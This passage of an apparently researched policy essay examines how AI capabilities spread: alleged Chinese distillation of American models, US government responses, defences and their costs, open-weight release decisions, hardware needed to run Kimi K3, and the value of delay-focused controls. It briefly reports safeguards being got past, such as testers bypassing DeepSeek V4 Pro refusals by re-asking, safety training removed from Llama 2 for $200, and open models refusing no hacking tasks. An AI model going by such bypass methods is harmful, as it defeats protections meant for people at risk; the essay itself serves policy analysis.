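The documents show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers often describe it openly. Much of the work is academic or aims at small models for industry, so the documents don't prove that the covert campaigns happened. Government papers encourage distillation as a way to bring AI into factories, but Reuters found none with instructions for companies to distil American models.

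### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, the office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale campaigns against American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them develop good defensive practice and explore ways to hold the foreign groups to account, but the memorandum imposed no penalty. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander".

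The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 15 April, would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions.

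Existing export controls restrict chips and some technology, but Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune that they do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Commerce Department's blacklist first, then imposing financial sanctions if they continue distilling. Z.ai's record suggests that blacklisting has limits. The department blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025, and the company has since released the GLM-5 series and, if the agencies are right, drawn billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude.

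Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would punish the fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that every AI company distils, including American ones that learn from Chinese open-weight models, and that any honest customer can turn saved answers into training data. The American companies' own past also invites an awkward comparison, because they trained on web text without asking most of the people who wrote it.

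### How much of the lag it explains

The counts of exchanges can't confirm Washington's view that distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed, because they measure how much the labs queried rival models, not how much they gained from it. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of the size it was building. The s1 experiment is a reason for some caution about that judgment, since 1,000 well-chosen examples can start a new skill.

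Epoch AI's guess, that distillation narrows a gap in compute by a factor of several, can be turned into months. If distillation makes each unit of a follower's compute worth m units, it shortens the lag by

12 × log m / log (e × g) months,

where e is the yearly gain in efficiency and g the yearly growth of the follower's compute, as before. Take "several" to mean three to five. With the tenfold yearly efficiency gain that Epoch AI thinks most likely, distillation saves three and a half to five months. With the slower gain that Ho and colleagues found, it saves five to eight. Added to the average Chinese lag of seven months, that would mean a lag of 10 to 15 months without distillation. The forecast by DeepSeek's researchers of a lag of up to nine months without American outputs implies a similar loss.

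The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same formula gave a lag of about seven and a half months for a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute and no distillation. If distillation saves four months, Chinese companies should be only three or four months behind on average. Either distillation helps less than Epoch AI guesses, or something else, such as poorer methods or less compute than assumed, holds them back by a similar amount. The lag alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

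Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap grew again during it. Chinese developers may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and a gap in points also grows when the leaders speed up. Still, this is not the pattern one would expect if the large campaigns were the main cause of the narrowing. SCSP itself warns that convergence "does not establish causation".

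Lambert argues against a large effect on the grounds that reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which another model's outputs can't replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A teacher's outputs are most useful earlier in training, when they give the student a first idea of how to approach a new kind of task. As companies spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, this early help accounts for less of the final result. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that frontier outputs give a model a good start in reasoning, but argues that losing them would not massively hamper Chinese laboratories.

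A teacher can still help with reinforcement learning by writing tasks or grading attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and that the campaigns sought tens of thousands of new tasks. natolambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, answers that the samples were few, that such grades are unreliable, and that nobody could afford to use the strongest models this way at full scale. But it also says that finding good tasks is now often the hardest part of the work, so buying tasks may be worth more than buying answers.

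The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how easily officials can overstate a case. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, and the timing supports him. Because of the export order in June, Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than four weeks when K3 appeared. Moonshot may have collected Fable's outputs for a later model, or learned from earlier versions of Claude.

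In April, Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He did not say when this might happen. Over the next six months, Chinese companies released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each stronger than the one before, which counts against a quick collapse.

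The first sign in his favour came in late November. A single anonymous source familiar with Z.ai told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason the company had missed its date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. The new chip rule may now delay the model further. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said that a new design let it perform like models of two to three trillion weights. If that is true, the company had found another way to make progress before it finished GLM-5.5. Interconnected likewise expects the setback from such safeguards to be temporary, and worst for independent laboratories, because large companies such as ByteDance have rich data of their own.

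### Defences and their cost to honest users

Developers can hide a model's reasoning, the most useful part of its output, as OpenAI did with o1. Google later stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for people to check how a model reached its answer, and it also hinders research. The s1 team could run its experiment only because Gemini's reasoning was still visible. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection, since a student model in the 2026 experiment learned something even from summaries.

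Developers can also look for suspicious customers. Anthropic describes using classifiers to search for patterns typical of distillation, sharing warnings with other companies, and applying stricter checks to accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Those groups include many of the people a developer would most like to help.

Even an accurate detector would also flag many honest customers, because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which are distilling, and its detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags one in a thousand honest accounts. It would flag 9,900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

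A customer wrongly suspected of distillation can at least appeal if their account is closed. But the September advisory also suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that each mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. For someone using the model to check a contract or a dose, a secretly degraded answer could do more harm than a refusal.

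The only complete defence against distillation is not to sell access to the strongest model. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to other developers, because too much of the business depends on it. He also questions how much the strongest closed models matter as teachers. Teams that publish their training recipes have struggled to use these models, and have often found that a smaller, less obvious one works better. Open-weight models are now good enough for much of this work, and their users can collect the outputs, or the full probabilities behind them, without anyone's permission.

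## Open weights and the decision to publish

Distilling a rival's model gives an ability to one company, while publishing a model's weights gives it to everyone who can run them, including people who could never have trained or distilled a model. Even a follower can end the exclusivity of the leader's old model worldwide by matching it and publishing the weights.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Users copy the files, alter them, pass them on and run them on private machines that the developer can't see. A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban customers and repair a filter that fails, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options once it releases the weights. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but anyone with the weights can often train it away. Sometimes they don't even need to.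 DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch their models, but Z.ai has no way to change the copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

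The permanence of open weights is also why many honest users want them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can't lose access that way, and its patients' data never leaves the building.

### The most willing developer

Suppose that n developers have matched a leader's model, and that each publishes its weights with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is

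1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each developer publishes | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If ten developers decide independently and each is 90% likely to hold back, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will release the capability. To keep that chance below 10%, each would have to be about 99% likely to hold back.

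Developers also differ in how willing they are to publish, which makes the average a poor guide. If nine developers would never publish and the tenth has a 90% chance of publishing, the average is 9%. Putting 9% into the formula gives a 61% chance that at least one will publish, but the true chance is 90%. How long a capability stays exclusive therefore depends on the most willing developer among those able to build it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take the same step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits will probably take it, even if nearly all the others judge it harmful.

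The assumption that developers decide independently whether to publish is doubtful, because most of those likely to publish a strong model are Chinese and answer to one government. Suppose Beijing has a 50% chance of forbidding publication, and that without a ban each of ten companies publishes with probability 20%. Each company's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes is 45%, compared with 65% if they decided independently. Companies also imitate one another, so one successful release can make others more likely to publish their next models.

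### From the LLaMA leak to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not get the weights back. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

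The formula also applies to people with access. If a developer gives its weights to 1,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the chance that at least one of them will is 63%. Sharing weights with a large group of outsiders is therefore much like publishing them, except that the developer doesn't choose the date.

Meta soon published deliberately, releasing Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Many people still expected open models to fall further behind. In April 2024, Withers told the US government in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. Three months later Meta published Llama 3.1-405B, which matched the best closed models. Withers had said only that the lag might grow, and the costs he named have since become a main reason for companies to stop publishing.

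American officials worried that foreign rivals would build on these releases. *Geopolitical Considerations*, from NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's design and training process to make models about as capable. It warned that such work could undercut the chip controls. In July 2024, the agency nevertheless recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

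Six months later the flow reversed when DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that let anyone use it, sell it or train other models on it. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, said R1 changed the leadership's mind. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025.

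Days after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that the resulting model stayed below the "High" danger level in its safety policy, and that in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. This comparison shows how one release makes the next easier to justify, since a developer does little extra harm by publishing an ability that people can already download.

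Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, the programming of what a website's users see. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says it was the first Chinese model to do so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company publish a model this capable. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

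Z.ai seems to have waited longer to release the weights of GLM-5.3. The model was out by the middle of September, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) is dated 22 October. Until a developer uploads the weights, it can still decide not to publish them. The defenders' head start after Mythos Preview was up to six and a half months if counted to 22 October, compared with about five months if counted to the model's first appearance.

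### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Companies publish weights when they expect to earn more from something else. When Mark Zuckerberg released Llama 3.1, he explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it circulated *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter supporting such models. The letter's signatories argue that customers who hold the weights can adapt them and won't become locked into one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights once they release them.

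Publishing a model's weights advertises a little-known company. Li's advice was to "expand the cake first" and then take a bite, meaning to become famous through open models and then sell access and other services. He added that American customers would not accept a service run by a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies also publish because they have too few chips to train their next models and serve every customer. A developer needs fewer chips if other people run the model on their own machines. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that cheap training lets Chinese companies afford to give models away, and that free models undercut the revenue of American companies.

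Most of these reasons to publish are stronger for a company that is behind, because it has less income to lose by giving its model away and more to gain from attention. As it nears the frontier, its model becomes worth selling, so it may become less willing to publish.

Meta's history fits this only partly, because it published Llama 3.1 when the model was as capable as the best available. But in July 2025, while Meta was spending heavily on chips and researchers, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release, for safety reasons. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed. The company still publishes small models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites one of them, Muse Glimmer, as a model that runs on a personal device.

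Alibaba divides its models in a similar way. It has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its service. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about income from the service. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. By April several other Chinese laboratories had also begun to withhold their latest weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites ChinaTalk's explanation that the laboratories could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away.

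Ball also argues that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. If a free model will match a developer's model in four months, the developer has only that long to earn back the cost of training. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. The record so far supports the critics, since customers still pay for closed models and companies still spend heavily to train them. That could change if the lag between closed and open models shrinks further or training costs keep rising.

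### Whether Beijing will close the door

Beijing could stop most of the strongest open releases at once by banning them. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's announcement, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, and some observers concluded that China had settled on openness. But Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, because Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability".

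Chinese officials have good reasons to keep models open. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the armed forces need a model's weights to run it offline on classified data, and that once they have the weights, no foreign supplier can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a published model. Free models also spread Chinese technology abroad, and downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge that government support has contributed substantially to the success of these models but may not continue.

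Hacking is the risk most likely to change the government's mind, because a model could be used to attack Chinese banks or power stations. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will do so, since the police can already trace almost anyone who tries to reach a large audience online in China. Officials let DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 be released, which showed that they did not yet consider the risk of hacking unacceptable. One possible reason, which an engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang, is that most people lack the computing power to use such a model at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has better models.

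Chinese officials were discussing restrictions before Xi spoke. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Chinese legal scholars had already proposed sorting models into tiers. At a meeting the Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that companies should only have to register basic models, should need a security assessment for frontier models, and should in principle not publish the most sensitive ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers everywhere base how openly they release a model on its demonstrated safety.

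On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers models deployed abroad but not access through websites, apps or a developer's service. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the change routine and says it targets no particular country.

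CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, described a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models. The draft is milder than the paper's title suggests, because most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But even a simple licence requirement would let officials block a particular release, which they have not done so far. And if ten companies need permission from the same office, one is much less likely to publish while the others hold back than if each decides alone. Companies in other countries would still publish models, though for now the leading American companies publish only models weaker than the ones they sell.

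The US government has been just as undecided. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called open models strategically valuable, as the State of AI Report notes. A year later, some officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than America's, whether or not it publishes the weights. A ban on business use would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still download the weights.

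### The machines needed to run a model

Once a model's weights are published, hardware is the main remaining barrier to running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each, so they fill about 1.4 terabytes. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the model runs well only if all 2.8 trillion are in fast memory.

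Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to run Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that each chip costs roughly $40,000, so eight would cost about $320,000, not including the rest of the server. One contributor to the online discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* suggests using about 21 H100s, or a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop computers that Nvidia launched at about $4,000 each. At that price, the hardware for a slow private copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $64,000. Webster's figure of millions of dollars is for running the most capable models at full capacity.

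A user can also rent the machines, as the rental company Vast.ai advertises in *Kimi K3*. If each B300 costs $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour, or under $7,000 for a week of continuous use. A small criminal group could afford this, though renting gives the cloud company a chance to notice and refuse.

Many open models are also cheap to use through someone else's service. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt to break into its simulated network would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro $0.28. Prices are not the same as computing costs, and V4 Pro got less far into the network than the Claude models. But an attacker could make about seventy attempts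 with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude, and may accept a lower success rate in exchange.

Kimi K3 is too large to fit in the memory of a single consumer graphics card. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, and the weights need about 44 times as much. But a later, much smaller model may reach the same scores. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a model running on a gaming card will match the benchmark scores of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, by April 2027.

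The wait can be much shorter for narrow skills. In contest mathematics, the 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came close to o1's first announced score about four months later, and it takes up only 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight. It did much less well on graduate science, so Epoch AI's estimate of the wait may be too short for broad knowledge and long tasks. Speed also matters, because a card that writes 50 tokens a second would need 23 days to write the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one network attack. The actual time would be shorter, since much of that total is text the model only has to read, which is faster.

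## What eroding bottlenecks imply for control through chokepoints

Many writers argue that because private datasets, secret methods and withheld models have rarely kept others out for long, governments that try to control AI through its inputs are wasting their effort. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) says export controls may slow competitors but "can't keep up with a technology that's cheap to copy". *You Can't Export Control the Future* (International Center for Law and Economics) recommends that governments worry less about whether adversaries can ever obtain computing power and more about protecting systems against misuse. *The Perils of Pausing AI* (Washington Free Beacon) argues that a treaty won't rein in AI, since one did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

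Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Scarce inputs that once kept an AI capability exclusive stopped doing so.
2. The inputs that are scarce today will go the same way.
3. Controls on inputs therefore can't keep a capability in few hands for good.
4. A control that doesn't last is not worth having.

The history of GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 supports the first step, and falling training costs make the second plausible for any fixed level of capability. But the conclusion concerns only denial, and it follows only if a temporary control achieves nothing.

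### Losing exclusivity without losing the lead

Cheaper training also helps the leader, so Sastry and colleagues think how much it weakens control through compute "largely depends on the importance of relative versus absolute capabilities". As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, a few developers will build the best ones, and governments can influence those developers through their chips. This would change if larger runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train one model across many small data centres.

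Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open weights and networks of developers have spread innovation around the world. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* also says Chinese and American models are approaching parity, but calls compute the deciding factor. Huawei still makes far less computing power than Nvidia, and no Chinese model has led the frontier. This shows that a country can lose exclusive use of one capability after another and stay ahead, though it doesn't prove that export controls produced the American lead, which predates them.

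A lead in AI protects people from only some dangers. Toner has heard the argument that the best models can defend against attacks by weaker ones, and thinks it works in some cases. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this defense would work in biology.

### Which claims people remember

A failed prediction makes a better story than one that came true, so the remembered claims may not be a fair sample. Let f be the share of all exclusivity claims that fail, and suppose that people are m times as likely to remember a failure as a success. The share of failures among the remembered claims is

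f × m / (f × m + 1 − f).

If half of all claims fail and failures are four times as likely to be remembered, 80% of remembered claims will be failures. If only 30% fail, failures will still make up 63% of remembered claims. We don't know how much more memorable failures actually are, so we can't work out the failure rate from the list of famous failures alone.

Some errors instead make exclusivity look more durable than it is. A claim with no end date seems to hold until somebody publicly disproves it, even if a rival has already matched the capability in secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

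Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that the American government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. This precedent is good evidence about controls on methods, which anyone can copy, but weak evidence about controls on chips.

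Their other precedents show how hard it is to count such cases as failures or successes. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against people who knowingly aid a crime. The broad ban never took effect, so it doesn't count as either. Kapoor and Narayanan call nuclear nonproliferation enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because it rests on a physical bottleneck. The Free Beacon's argument leaves out that nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than President Kennedy feared.

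### Controls that bought time

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are the best example in AI of controls that probably lengthened a lag without making it permanent. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that China's own immersion lithography machines, an older class than ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, were not yet ready for production. Chiu adds that American and allied companies still service equipment in China, which speeds up the country's progress. Just Security has doubts about export controls but agrees that those on this equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. How long China would have taken without them is a matter of judgment.

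Controls on finished models have produced much shorter delays. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal to comparable capabilities available elsewhere. That is probably part of the reason, but Anthropic had also added a safeguard, which gave officials another reason to relent. By contrast, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders at least five months.

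### Control at the frontier

Sastry and colleagues make the most careful case for governing AI through compute, which they consider the easiest input to control. They describe how governments could use it to find out who is training large models, for instance through reports from cloud companies. Governments could also steer chips toward beneficial projects and enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

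In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues expect these tools to become less effective. Some specialised models need little compute, and AlphaFold 2 took less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt consumer hardware, to protect privacy and keep the burden small. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. The exemption makes the policy tolerable, but it also means that more and more capabilities will fall outside it. They propose using large, governable computers early to build defences against what people will later do with small ones, so even their case for compute controls depends partly on gaining time to prepare.

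Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite lesson from eroding bottlenecks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require any group of more than 16 H100 chips to be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

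The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would defeat a treaty that capped only compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and so escape all monitoring. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 do today. At the tenfold yearly fall that Epoch AI considers most likely, the first change would take two years and the second 14 months. A breakthrough could also arrive without warning. The transformer alone saved about two years' worth of compute, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

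Their best argument is that no defence would work against an uncontrollable superintelligence, so the only safe policy is to keep everyone from building it, including the current leaders. They estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, would last perhaps a couple of years.

Research is much harder to police than chips. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a small team produced DeepSeek-R1, and tracking people will reveal less as AI does more of the research. The treaty also comes late for models that anyone can already download, because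 nobody can recall the copies. R1 is one of these models, and by their figures it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed cap.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. They accept the plan's drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller, or that companies can learn to control such systems while developing them, has little reason to agree.

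### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 to keep AI that could help cause mass deaths away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They treat great-power rivalry separately, expecting states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. Toner lists the three parts of their nonproliferation plan: tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers.

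The case for the plan is that a single attack could kill millions, and some group will probably attempt one. China's short lag is also weak evidence about terrorists, who can't assemble thousands of chips and a team of researchers. They usually gain access when somebody publishes a model's weights, so the plan depends on the developer most willing to publish.

Toner objects that indefinite denial would mean monitoring more and more people, because a task that needs a world-class cluster often runs on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She does not object to the three measures in themselves, and she favours limited efforts to delay wide access. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Much of the public disagreement is therefore about how long controls are supposed to last.

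Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is infeasible because it would delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, and making it last would require governments to license models, restrict open weights and limit access to developers' services. They add that it is brittle, since a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that attackers will get around any single point of control, but proposes several layers, including compute thresholds and limits on access to running models. Layers help when each would fail for a different reason, but published weights get past these two because the person who downloads a model neither trains it nor asks its developer for access.

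Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These may lie in what someone with a downloaded model still lacks. Training a stronger model takes chips. Running a very large one takes data-centre hardware, which a cloud company can refuse to rent out. Making a pathogen takes materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether the instructions came from an AI or a textbook. Hacking offers fewer chokepoints, because an attack needs little more than a computer and a vulnerable target.

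### Adapting instead

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer to build defences before a capability spreads. She suggests, for example, stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics and helping power and water companies improve their security. AISI measures the same interval for hacking and calls it "preparation time".

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out where such defences can act. They trace harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two links. Adaptation leaves them alone and acts on the rest, by avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects. Against a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, the company could:

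- make employees' contact details harder to find, which avoids some attacks
- train staff to spot such emails and let few people open sensitive files, which defends against the rest
- keep some false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful.

These adaptation measures work whichever model a criminal uses, and they don't take the model away from honest users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that controls become harder to run as the number of developers grows. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. The paper still presents adaptation as a complement to controls, not a replacement.

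Kapoor and Narayanan rely on it more heavily, and cite the history of software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended.

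Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies will favour attackers however well people prepare, and that even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may be able to act before defences are ready. Toner shares part of this worry. She doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she does not offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

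Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all of this. So it is fair to compare leaky controls with the defences that governments will actually build.

### What an extra month of delay buys

A simple calculation shows when delay is worth having. Start the clock when a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier. Attackers get it after a lag of L months, which a control extends by x months. Defences take D months to deploy. The period in which attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready is

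E = max(0, D − L − x).

With a lag of six months, the exposure in months is:

| Extra delay | Defences take 4 months | Defences take 9 months | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 months | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a capability will spread in six months and defences take four, the defences are ready two months early, and delaying the spread further only adds a margin for error. If defences take nine months, each of the first three months of extra delay removes a month of exposure, and a fourth removes none. For a government that thinks the two cases are equally likely, each of those first three months reduces expected exposure by half a month.

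In the table, defenders start on the first day. If they start three months late, the four-month defence leaves one month of exposure and the nine-month defence leaves six. Starting a month sooner can therefore reduce exposure as much as delaying attackers by a month. That is why Toner counts better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as a second way to lengthen the buffer.

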